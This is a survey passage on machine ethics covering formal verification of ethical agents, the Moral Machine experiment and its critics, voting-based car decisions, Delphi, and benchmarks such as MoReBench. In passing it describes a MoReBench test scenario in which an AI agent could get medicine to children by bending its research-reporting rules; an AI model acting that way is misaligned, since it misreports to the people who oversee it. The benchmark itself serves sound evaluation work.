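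The ranking is crude in other cases because it depends on whether a plan might violate a concern, not on how likely or how bad the violation would be. The system would choose a plan that was almost certain to kill a pedestrian over one with a tiny chance of touching a manned aircraft. The planner also has to predict the dangers correctly. In the prototype, Dennis and colleagues wrote the planner's answers for each scenario by hand.

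### Proving what an agent will choose

Dennis and her colleagues chose this design mainly because regulators might one day have to certify such an aircraft, and they wanted to offer a proof as well as test flights. They used model checking, in which a computer explores every possible run of a program and looks for one that violates a stated property. This covers every case in the model, while testing covers only the cases that somebody tries. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) report in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that their agent always chooses the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs".

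*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, written with Winfield, applies model checking to his consequence engine. It uses a version of the e-puck experiment on a five-by-five grid, with a hole in the centre square, one robot and two simulated humans. At each step, each human had an even chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its destination, but could not prove that the humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger.

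The researchers proved a narrower property. If the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, the human never fell in. In the same model, however, the second human had a 72 per cent chance of falling, because the robot's first move always took it to the far corner, where it had no safe path to her. The proof did not cover whether the robot would put itself in a position to attempt a rescue. The engine looked only one action ahead, so it could not avoid moves that would leave it with only bad options later.

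In a second test, the researchers removed the grid and gave the engine four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four bad outcomes, giving 65,536 possible cases: the human or the robot falling into the hole, and the human or the robot colliding with something. Model checking established that the engine never chose an action that put the human in the hole unless every other action would too. This shows that the engine ranked outcomes as its designers intended.

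### A house that would not evacuate

A proof of this kind takes the ethical policy as given. For the brake-failure example, Dennis and colleagues print a program that lists the four ranks in reverse, which would make driving into the manned aircraft the best plan. This is presumably a misprint, since they report that the agent turned left. But an agent with the reversed list would still choose the best plan according to its policy, and proving this would not reveal the mistake.

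Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a real mistake that was harder to spot. They were developing a smart home that followed the principle of double effect, under which a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. In a fire at night, the house was supposed to turn on the lights and tell people to leave.

They gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. Both values look reasonable, and their total is positive. But people needed the lights on to see their way out. A slightly bad consequence was therefore the means to a very good one, so the principle kept the house from evacuating people.

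One possible repair is to treat the use of electricity as a separate result of having the lights on. The waste is then a side effect of the rescue rather than a means to it. Dennis and Fisher are inclined to accept this, although the team that built the system could not agree on a solution. The repair changes nothing about the fire, the people or the lights, which suggests that the principle is very sensitive to how a programmer divides up events.

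They conclude that it is not enough for the people affected to read a specification and approve it, since many would have approved this one. They recommend proving both that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, as the grid experiments tried to show, and that it does the right thing in particular situations, for example that the house always evacuates in a fire, by day or night. The second kind of proof would have caught the mistake, but somebody has to think of the situation first.

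Turilli's method would benefit from both. A model checker could prove that a phone never saves a picture of anyone who has refused, which would rule out the perverse fourth design. Checking particular situations might have revealed the problem in the case of the man attacked in the street.

### Recent specifications

Complete machines are much harder to verify than the small decision-making components in these experiments. A model checker can explore a list of four ranked concerns far more easily than a large neural network, for example. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes fully formal verification of complex systems as unrealistic, partly because they are too large and partly because some of their components do not use explicit symbols. Systems that learn new ethical principles are likely to be especially difficult to verify, according to the paper.

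Recent work has mostly extended the range of rules that designers can specify. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) address norms beyond privacy and safety in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. Researchers have applied rules of this kind to a firefighting drone and to a robot that helps people dress. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) uses Petri nets, which are mathematically precise diagrams of how a system moves from one state to another.

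*Formal Raising* (2026) describes two projects that use deontic logic. Priya and Rao add time to it, so that a rule can cover how a system behaves over a period as well as in a single state. They apply it to a program that predicts loans and to COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Ghosh and Smith allow for changing surroundings and multiple agents, and use a drone as their example.

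*Formal Raising* proposes to check an AI system's ethics throughout its development, whereas the earlier work checked a finished agent. When principles conflict, the system follows a priority order and explains the result. Developers can change that order to suit different uses, so two systems that rank the principles differently could pass the same kind of check and still treat the same person differently.

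## The Moral Machine: collecting human judgements on a large scale

An engineer who ranks one principle above another needs a basis for the ranking. The Andersons used the judgements of professional ethicists. The Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016, collected judgements from anyone who visited.

The Moral Machine is a website that presents a survey as a game and does not control any vehicle. Its designers wanted to know how people think driverless cars should behave in unavoidable accidents. They argue that an answer that ethicists agreed on would still be useless if the public rejected it and refused to buy the cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

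### How the game works

In each dilemma, a driverless car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). The player sees a picture of each outcome, can open a written description, and clicks on the outcome she prefers.

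Each session has 13 dilemmas. Two dilemmas test each of six attributes, and one is entirely random. The attributes are the number of characters and their age, sex, fitness, social status and species (human or pet). The program also randomly varies whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and which group dies if the car stays on course. Each group contains one to five characters drawn from 20 types, including doctors, criminals, homeless people and dogs. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas.

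### Measuring the effect of one attribute

Nine attributes vary together, so a single decision reveals little about the effect of any one of them. Awad and colleagues separated the effects with conjoint analysis, a survey method that compares averages over many decisions.

To measure the effect of age, they compared how often players spared young characters and how often they spared elderly ones. The young characters were sometimes in the car and sometimes on the road, and they crossed sometimes legally and sometimes not. Since the program assigned these details at random, they favoured the young about as often as the elderly, and their influence cancelled out over millions of decisions. The remaining difference is the average effect of age:

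P(young spared) − P(elderly spared) = 0.49

When one group is young and the other elderly, exactly one survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Players therefore spared the young about 74.5 per cent of the time and the elderly about 25.5 per cent. An effect of 0 would mean that age made no difference, and an effect of 1 would mean that players always spared the young.

The effect of 0.49 is an average over people as well as dilemmas. It would be the same whether every player spared the young about three times out of four, or about three quarters of players always spared the young and the rest always spared the elderly.

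### What players preferred

Players' three strongest preferences were to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare women, the physically fit, people of higher status and people crossing legally. Of the individual characters, they most often spared babies, girls, boys and pregnant women, and they spared criminals less often than dogs.

Awad and colleagues compare these preferences with the rules that a German government commission proposed in 2017, which they describe as the only official guidelines at the time. Like the players, the commission put human life above animal life, but it left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. It also prohibited any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the players' strongest preferences.

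Almost half a million players answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women, though men's preference was weaker.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 players and grouped them by the similarity of their nine average effects, which produced three clusters:

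- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for sparing the young is much weaker than in the other two.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Its players had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and stronger ones for women, the young, the fit and people of high status.

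These differences correlate with culture and institutions. Across 72 countries, the more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its players' choices differed from those of American players (a correlation of 0.49). Players from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger group, and those from collectivistic cultures had a weaker preference for saving the young. Players from richer countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare people who crossed illegally. Players from countries with greater economic inequality treated high-status and low-status characters more unequally. Awad and colleagues suggest explanations, for example that people become more tolerant of rule-breaking when they often see it go unpunished, but they do not claim to have identified the causes.

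### Who played

The players were self-selected, and most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. A country needed only 101 players to be included in the cluster analysis.

Awad and colleagues reply that it would have been close to impossible to collect representative samples large enough to test nine attributes in so many countries. They also note that their clusters resemble cultural groupings other researchers had found, which would be surprising if the answers were mostly noise. They reweighted the US players to match the national population in gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference between passengers and pedestrians.

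The reweighting eases concern about sampling bias in those four characteristics in one country, but it cannot correct for other differences between people who play a game about driverless cars and people who do not. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers should not treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

### The option the game left out

Players have no way to say that a car should ignore people's sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that the game therefore exaggerates how much people want cars to discriminate.

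One study asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how manufacturers should program driverless cars, with a separate question for each attribute. About half had to choose which group to kill, and their answers closely matched those collected by the Moral Machine. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally. In the question about men and women, 87.7 per cent of those forced to choose saved the women, while 97.9 per cent of those given the third option chose equal treatment.

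In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues object that the third option was the only one without the word "kill". They argue that fewer people would choose the same policy if it were described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection in a second study, where they reworded the option to say that the car decides whom to save and kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but remained very high for sex, fitness and status.

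The reply also contains unpublished data from the Moral Machine itself. After the 13 dilemmas, players could set a slider for each attribute, where the middle position meant equal treatment. The table compares the results of the three methods.

| Attribute | Choices in the game | Most common slider preference | Bigman and Gray, with an equal option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | More lives | More lives | More lives |
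| Age | Young, strongly | Young | Equal (about 80%) |
| Lawfulness | Lawful | Lawful | Equal at first; lawful (53.1%) after rewording |
| Status | Higher status | Equal | Equal (84.7% after rewording) |
| Sex | Women, weakly | Equal | Equal (92.6% after rewording) |
| Fitness | Fit, weakly | Equal | Equal (88.8% after rewording) |

The two teams therefore disagree less than their papers suggest. On sex, fitness and status, most people want equal treatment when they can ask for it. The main disagreement is about age, where the slider data are not decisive. Each slider started at an estimate of the player's preference based on her choices in the game, which may have drawn her answer towards those choices. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at players who had moved a given slider, but the starting point may have influenced those players too.

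They also argue that players who thought age should not matter could have ignored it and decided on other grounds, such as who was crossing legally. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. This is a fair point about age, but it is less convincing for status, because players favoured executives over homeless people in the game and then used the sliders to say the two should be treated equally. Awad and colleagues see this as a possible implicit bias that players would not want a car to act on.

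### From preferences to policy

In the game, there is no uncertainty about who is in front of the car or who will die. Awad and colleagues call this technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the experiment manageable. It limits what an engineer can take from the results, because the average effect of 0.49 applies only to deaths that are certain. If a car could avoid a 30 per cent risk of killing an elderly man only by running a 10 per cent risk of killing a child, an engineer could not work out from that figure which risk people would choose, or what they would want if the sensors might have mistaken a short adult for the child.

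Awad and colleagues also say that public preferences should not necessarily decide policy. They want policymakers to know these preferences so they can explain unpopular rules and prepare for anger when, for example, a car kills a child to save an adult. Yet they describe machine ethics as an opportunity to decide together what is right and make sure machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

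The second position is much harder to defend. For example, their own finding about inequality implies that a car following local preferences would give poor people the least protection in some of the countries where they are already worst off.

### A car that takes a vote

Three of the Moral Machine's researchers helped to design a system that would use its data to make decisions. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* contrasts this with Edmond Awad's statement that the experiment's original purpose was purely descriptive. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) argues that because there are no agreed ethical principles to program, a machine can use society's opinions as an approximation. A self-driving car would consult these opinions only when it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

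The system used 18.3 million decisions by 1.3 million players, whom Noothigattu and colleagues call voters. It describes each outcome x by 23 numbers, such as how many girls or doctors are in the group and whether they are crossing legally. Each voter has a list of weights, β, one for each number. Multiplying the numbers by the weights and adding up the results gives the outcome's score for that voter, β·x. The model allows for some randomness in people's choices, so the probability that she prefers outcome x to outcome z is

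P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 84 per cent. The program finds the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable.

A car cannot run 1.3 million models in a fraction of a second, so the program averages everyone's weights in advance. In a new dilemma, the car uses the average weights to score each outcome and picks the outcome with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this outcome would win under many common voting rules if the voters' preferences were distributed as the averaged model predicts, so they do not have to choose between those rules.

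However, averaging can change the result of a vote. Suppose two voters favour the first of two outcomes by one point each and a third voter favours the second by four points. The first outcome's average lead is (1 + 1 − 4)/3, or about −0.67, so the car picks the second outcome. In a vote among the three individual models, the first outcome would win with 56 per cent of the expected vote.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often this kind of discrepancy occurs. In 3,000 simulated dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same winner as a vote based on the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options, and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures show that averaging loses little, but the researchers say they had no way to check how often the system chooses what the real voters would choose.

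The individual models are probably the weaker part, because the program had to estimate 23 weights for each voter from only about 14 decisions. In a test with simulated voters whose true weights were known, it found the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 decisions per voter and 92.4 per cent of the time with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect many individual errors to cancel out when the models are averaged. Errors from careless answers may cancel out, but a bias that most voters share would remain. The weights include sex and profession, so the car would act on the preferences about status that players rejected when they set the sliders.

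The method looks more promising where voters know the subject. Some of the same researchers applied it to a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared possible recipients, many of them up to 100 times. The resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* continues the theoretical work of identifying voting rules that suit such systems.

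### Language models in the same dilemmas

Researchers have since given the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models as text instead of pictures. *SimBench* (2025), for example, gives a model a list of who will die if the car stays on course and who will die if it swerves, and has the model choose.

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models broadly shared people's preferences for sparing humans over pets and for saving more lives, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 departed from human preferences in other ways. The models' preferences also tended to be more extreme than people's. This may be partly because each model was compared with an average over many people. Human averages are moderate partly because people disagree, and a single person who always spared the young would look just as extreme.

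A second study, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), tested 52 models. Open models with more than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and proprietary models came relatively close to human preferences.

The largest study is Takemoto's *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026). It covers 75 configurations of models from families including GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek. Takemoto gave most of them 10,000 dilemmas and calculated the same nine average effects as for the human players. He then measured each model's distance from people:

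D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

where m₁ to m₉ are the model's effects and h₁ to h₉ the human ones. The distance fell as models grew, but slowly: ten times as many parameters reduced it by about 21 per cent. Measuring size in billions of parameters, his simplest fitted line gives a distance of about 1.4 for a model with one billion and 0.7 for a model with a thousand billion. A distance of 0.7 is equivalent to missing the human figure by 0.23 on every attribute.

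Size explained only about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering came closer to human judgements, especially among the smaller models. After allowing for size, Takemoto detected no effect of release date, but 95 per cent of the models dated from 2024 or 2025, a short period in which to detect one.

A smaller distance does not necessarily mean better moral judgement. The human effect of age is 0.49, so a model that always spared the young would be 0.51 away, and a model that ignored age would be 0.49 away. The two models score almost equally badly on age, although the second does what most of Bigman and Gray's participants asked for. Takemoto also notes that the human averages come mostly from Western players.

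A small distance also does not show that a model worked out the answer for itself. The model could have learned from its training data that people prefer to save children and larger groups, and applied this to new cases. This is possible even if, as Takemoto argues, models could not have memorised his dilemmas because he generated them by combining attributes in a vast number of ways.

Agreement between language models and people looks weaker when measured country by country. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes MultiTP, a version of the experiment in 107 languages. Its creators compared 19 language models with the preferences of individual countries and found only weak agreement for most.

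### How stable the models' answers are

Takemoto found that large models differed less from one another than small ones, and he interprets this as greater reliability. However, models can have similar averages even if each one changes its answers when the wording of a question changes. Oh and Demberg examined this problem with Moral Machine dilemmas in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites their work as evidence that models may react too strongly to superficial changes in a prompt.

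Studies of other dilemmas suggest that some kinds of change affect models' verdicts more than others. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva used personal conflicts described on Reddit. Superficial edits changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is within the range of 4 to 13 per cent that changed when models were given the same question again. Telling the story from another person's point of view changed 24.3 per cent. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports inconsistency as high as 78 per cent in its most extreme settings, even with the scenario and the moral theory held fixed, but it used only a few scenarios.

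Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts were least stable in morally ambiguous cases. If crash dilemmas follow the same pattern, a model's answers would be most stable when choosing between a person and a cat, and least stable in the close cases where a designer would most want guidance.

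## Delphi and later language models: moral judgement learned from text

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put online Delphi, a program that gave a moral verdict on almost anything a visitor typed (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*). Its range was wider than that of the Moral Machine, whose dilemmas all concern a car whose brakes have failed. Delphi was a language model that had learned from written moral judgements, so it needed only a phrase in ordinary English. Truth-Teller had needed a hand-made network for every case, and GenEth had needed an ethicist's scores.

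### Learning from 1.7 million judgements

Delphi was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements by online workers about short descriptions of situations. About 1.5 million came from one dataset of everyday situations, and the rest came from collections of short stories, offensive remarks and clear-cut ethical cases. Most of the workers were white, educated Americans.

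Jiang and colleagues started with Unicorn, an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on common-sense questions. They chose it because many moral judgements depend on common sense. Recognising why nobody should ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, for example, requires knowledge of live wires. They then trained the model further to match the workers' verdicts. Delphi replies with a short phrase such as "it's rude", or with yes or no and a few words of explanation.

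Delphi adjusts its answers to small changes in context. It classes killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It labels throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude. Nobody wrote rules for these cases, whereas a designer working top-down would have had to foresee each exception or find a principle that covered them.

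The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), traces the method to Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements about varied cases and look for patterns in them. Rawls later added that principles of justice must sometimes correct what most people think. Together these steps make up reflective equilibrium, the method the Andersons borrowed, but Delphi carries out only the first. Jiang and colleagues chose to start there partly because computers apply abstract rules badly and partly because learning from a crowd gives researchers less room to build in their own values.

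### What the accuracy figure measures

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on Norm Bank examples excluded from its training and compared it with general-purpose models.

| Model | Answers that match the workers' |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.2% |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 | 79.5% |
| Delphi, trained on 0.1% of the examples | 86.9% |
| Delphi | 92.8% |

Delphi's developers conclude that AI systems need explicit teaching from "moral textbooks", but the figures also fit a more modest explanation. A few examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 points, taking it past GPT-4, without changing its parameters. The examples probably showed GPT-3 what sort of answer these workers give. Delphi also did most of its learning from a thousandth of the data, so the underlying model must already have contained much of what it needed. The rest of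 the training taught it to predict one group's judgements more exactly.

The test has the same weakness as SIROCCO's. If the workers shared a prejudice, a model without it would lose marks.

### Delphi in public

Visitors sent Delphi more than four million queries, and many visitors were looking for mistakes. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable and spending $15 million as okay, and gave a negative verdict only at $15 billion. Visitors also easily got racist, sexist and even pro-genocidal verdicts. The institute added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards required users to accept conditions before asking anything.

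Jiang and colleagues acknowledge Delphi's biases and its poor grasp of other cultures and of the law. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes their example that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. A rule could handle that case easily but would do worse with their next example, running a red light in an emergency.

### Whether a prediction is also a verdict

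Talat, Blix and colleagues argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) that better accuracy would not solve the problem. An earlier version, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), called the whole enterprise "rooted in a category error".

Some of Talat and colleagues' objections concern the data. Delphi's answer that it is bad to drink soy milk if one is allergic to soy is health advice. Its answer is "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee while pregnant and for drinking coffee as a Mormon, which doesn't distinguish a medical caution from a religious rule. The descriptions also leave out most of what a person in the situation would know. They cite an experiment in which people chose differently when they faced a moral dilemma in virtual reality than when they read about it.

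Talat and colleagues mainly object that Delphi's designers describe it as a model of what people think, but it outputs judgements about what they ought to think. A survey might find that most respondents disapprove of an act, whereas Delphi returns "it's wrong". Talat and colleagues add that ethics develops through argument and dissent, so an average of the opinions people hold at one moment cannot replace that process. No one can hold the program responsible for its answers, either.

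The 2025 paper responds to several of these points. It describes Delphi as a system that predicts the judgements of US participants, and releases the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents. It defends mixing morals and manners by citing psychologists who find no coherent boundary between the two. It also agrees that a crowd's prejudices need top-down correction, and reports two experiments with hybrid designs.

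The reply about manners is reasonable but does not cover soy allergies. Calling Delphi a predictor only partly answers the main objection, because the program still phrases its predictions as verdicts. An answer such as "about 80 per cent of these workers would call this rude" would be descriptive, and would also show the user when the workers disagreed. The distinction between prediction and verdict is harder to maintain once Delphi's output controls something. Other researchers have used it to steer software agents in text-based games towards socially acceptable actions, where its predictions act as norms.

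### Moral performance and moral competence

Later language models discuss moral questions fluently without being trained on a special collection of moral verdicts. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite a study by Dillion and colleagues in which a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. However, perceived expertise is weak evidence of actual expertise. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the effect of fluent text to seeing faces in clouds, because coherent language suggests a mind even to readers who know they are dealing with a computer.

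*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them because of the morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a co-author, explained to his university, UAB, why this matters in practice, using the example of a model that decides how to allocate organ transplants. Nobody can test such a model on every patient in advance, but if it gives good answers for good reasons, there is some basis for expecting good answers about patients it was not tested on.

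The distinction is hard to test because of what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. As Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) summarise it in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning without stable underlying commitments. Suppose two models both advise a doctor against lying to a patient. One has represented the patient's interest in knowing the truth, and the other has learned that disapproval usually follows the words "lying to a patient". They may agree on every ordinary case and disagree only on an unusual one, such as a patient who has asked the doctor to keep bad news from her.

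Haas and colleagues name two further difficulties. Moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, and people with different moral views use the same model worldwide. They recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory tests. Roughly, adversarial tests are designed to expose imitation, and confirmatory tests are designed to find positive signs of competence.

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, criticises researchers for concentrating on whether models match human moral judgements. The earlier *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), used a more demanding test, scoring models on how well they identified the relevant features of a case, weighed them and reached a conclusion. The models did as well as people or better under favourable conditions, but much worse when they had to pick out the relevant features from irrelevant ones.

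### MoReBench

Moor suggested asking a machine to justify its decisions and assessing the justifications. The *MoReBench* benchmark (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,000 moral dilemmas, each accompanied by a list of things that good reasoning about it should include or avoid.

In 586 of the cases, a person wants advice, for example about whether to force down an unappetising meal a friend cooked. In the other 414, an AI agent has to decide what to do. For example, one agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the rules for reporting its research.

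Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy to write the lists, which they call rubrics. Each rubric has between 20 and 49 criteria, and there are 23,018 in all. The writer gives each criterion a weight, from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful, and a second expert reviews the result. A response satisfies a positive criterion by meeting it and a negative one by avoiding it. As Chiu and colleagues describe the scoring in words, a response that satisfies everything gets 100 and one that satisfies nothing gets 0, which amounts to

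score = 100 × (total weight of the criteria satisfied) / (total weight of all criteria)

with minus signs ignored. Suppose a rubric has four criteria, with weights of 3, 2, 1 and −3. A response that meets the first two, misses the third and avoids the fourth scores 100 × 8/9, or 89. If it also gives the harmful advice that the fourth criterion describes, it scores 56. The equation printed in the paper does not quite match this description, since it produces a scale from −1 to 1 and, read literally, rewards the harmful advice.

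Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether a response meets each criterion. Chiu and colleagues compared several candidate judges with human experts. The best scored 77.5 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy and GPT-oss-120b scored 76.3, so both make a fair number of mistakes. GPT-oss-120b cost about an eightieth as much to run as the best judge.

For their main results, Chiu and colleagues scored the thinking traces of 14 models on 500 of the cases. A thinking trace is the text that a reasoning model generates before its final answer.

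| What the criteria cover | Share of all criteria | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Setting out the reasoning clearly | 13.1% | 53.6% |
| Weighing the considerations against one another | 24.2% | 47.9% |
| Giving helpful guidance | 16.1% | 50.1% |
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% |

(The paper's text gives lower averages than its own table, for example 41.5 per cent for weighing. The model-by-model results agree with the table.)

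The models avoided harmful advice much more reliably than they weighed considerations against each other. In one case about an AI chess tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to recognise that relying on the tutor could weaken independent thinking and so lead to worse tournament results. When Chiu and colleagues also asked models to reason within a specified moral theory, the models averaged 65.9 per cent for Kantian ethics, 64.8 for utilitarianism and 58.0 for virtue ethics.

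Success in mathematics, programming or general knowledge did not predict a good score on MoReBench, and the largest model in a family never had the highest score. Chiu and colleagues suggest that larger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. When they adjusted the scores to penalise length, the largest model came first in four of the five families they compared. Another possible explanation for the original results is that moral reasoning is a separate ability that training has neglected.

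A trace is therefore an imperfect record of reasoning, and companies usually release only a summary of the traces from their proprietary models. Scores for traces and for final answers were only loosely related. The correlation was 0.21 before adjusting for length and 0.47 after, and neither was statistically significant with so few models.

### Asking models to write the rubrics

Zhu and Lazar used the same cases in June 2026 and reached a much more favourable conclusion. Lazar had pressed for harder tests and had also co-written the two critical papers on moral competence by Kilov and Snoswell.

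Zhu and Lazar point out that the philosophers listed everything a good analysis might contain, while the models wrote an analysis. An essay may leave out a consideration because its writer thought it unimportant. They therefore asked models to write rubrics too, and had the judge check how many of the philosophers' criteria appeared in some form in the models' rubrics.

| Model | Score for its written analysis | Human criteria captured in its rubric |
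|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

In 100 cases chosen because the human rubrics had the most unmatched material, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that only a model had included and 2,542 that only a human had, a ratio of 2.26. Many of the models' extra points were general advice about reasoning, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion or admitting uncertainty. Excluding the two categories that cover such advice lowers the ratio to about 1.4. Humans contributed slightly more points than the models on consequences, harms and benefits.

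Zhu and Lazar then examined the wording of the human criteria. MoReBench's instructions require each criterion to describe something most good answers would include, and they found that 44 per cent did not meet this standard. GPT-5.4 proposed more general versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them. With the new wording, the average score for 13 models' written analyses rose from 70.9 to 89.3. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the 13, but their scores rose by about as much as those of the other models.

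This is good evidence that the original scores understate what models know, but weaker evidence that models reason well. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured almost as much of the human rubrics as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its written analyses were far worse. Listing considerations is evidently much easier than using them. After the rewriting, the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the revised test hardly separates a small model from a leading one.

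Some of the strictness that the rewriting was meant to remove may have been useful. Zhu and Lazar observe that human criteria sometimes required a response both to identify a consideration and to explain how it affected the overall reasoning. They treat this as a fault because each criterion should cover one thing. But if a criterion covers only the consideration, a model can get full marks by mentioning it and then ignoring it. Adding a separate criterion for the explanation would meet the one-thing requirement without making the test easier.

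Zhu and Lazar say that nobody can tell whether a score of 60 is good without human analyses for comparison. MoReBench includes a small comparison of this kind. To check the rubrics, Chiu and colleagues had experts write about 500 words of reasoning on each of 30 cases. The essays meant to be high-quality averaged 0.53, where 1 is perfect. A second set, which argued well for the opposite conclusions, averaged 0.55. The similar scores suggest that the rubrics do not favour one verdict over another. Trained philosophers also fell well short of full marks on rubrics written by other philosophers, which supports Zhu and Lazar's view that a mediocre score does not prove poor reasoning.

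The two papers are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Models can name most of the considerations that philosophers name. MoReBench gives some reason to think they are worse at weighing them, but its scores depend heavily on the wording of the criteria and on how much a model writes down. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had some of the lowest scores for thinking traces but, under Zhu and Lazar's original wording, the highest score for written analyses.

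### Tests of values and tests of norms

In August 2026 Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, in *Position*, argued that much of the research tests the wrong thing. They distinguish two problems. The value problem is to predict how a population π would answer a moral question q, that is, the distribution of judgements j:

P(j | q, π)

The norm problem is to take a question and a moral theory T and produce a judgement, with a justification that validly derives it from T's principles and the relevant features of the case. A model may predict public opinion perfectly without being able to defend any of its answers. It can also reason correctly from T and still predict public opinion badly, if most of the public rejects T.

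Delphi and the Moral Machine both address the value problem. Kierans and colleagues object only when researchers present such results as evidence about norms. Their main example is Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts people's moral concerns into types such as care, fairness and loyalty. Researchers give its questionnaires to language models and draw conclusions about the models' moral reasoning. A model's answers may give great weight to harm, but that does not settle what to do about it. A utilitarian would add up the harms to everyone, while a Kantian would refuse to use one person as a mere means even if that reduced the total.

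MoReBench comes closer to testing norms, but Kierans and colleagues think its criteria mix considerations from different theories, so a low score does not show whether a model misunderstood a principle or misapplied it. They want shared, formal statements of what each theory requires, and datasets that experts have checked.

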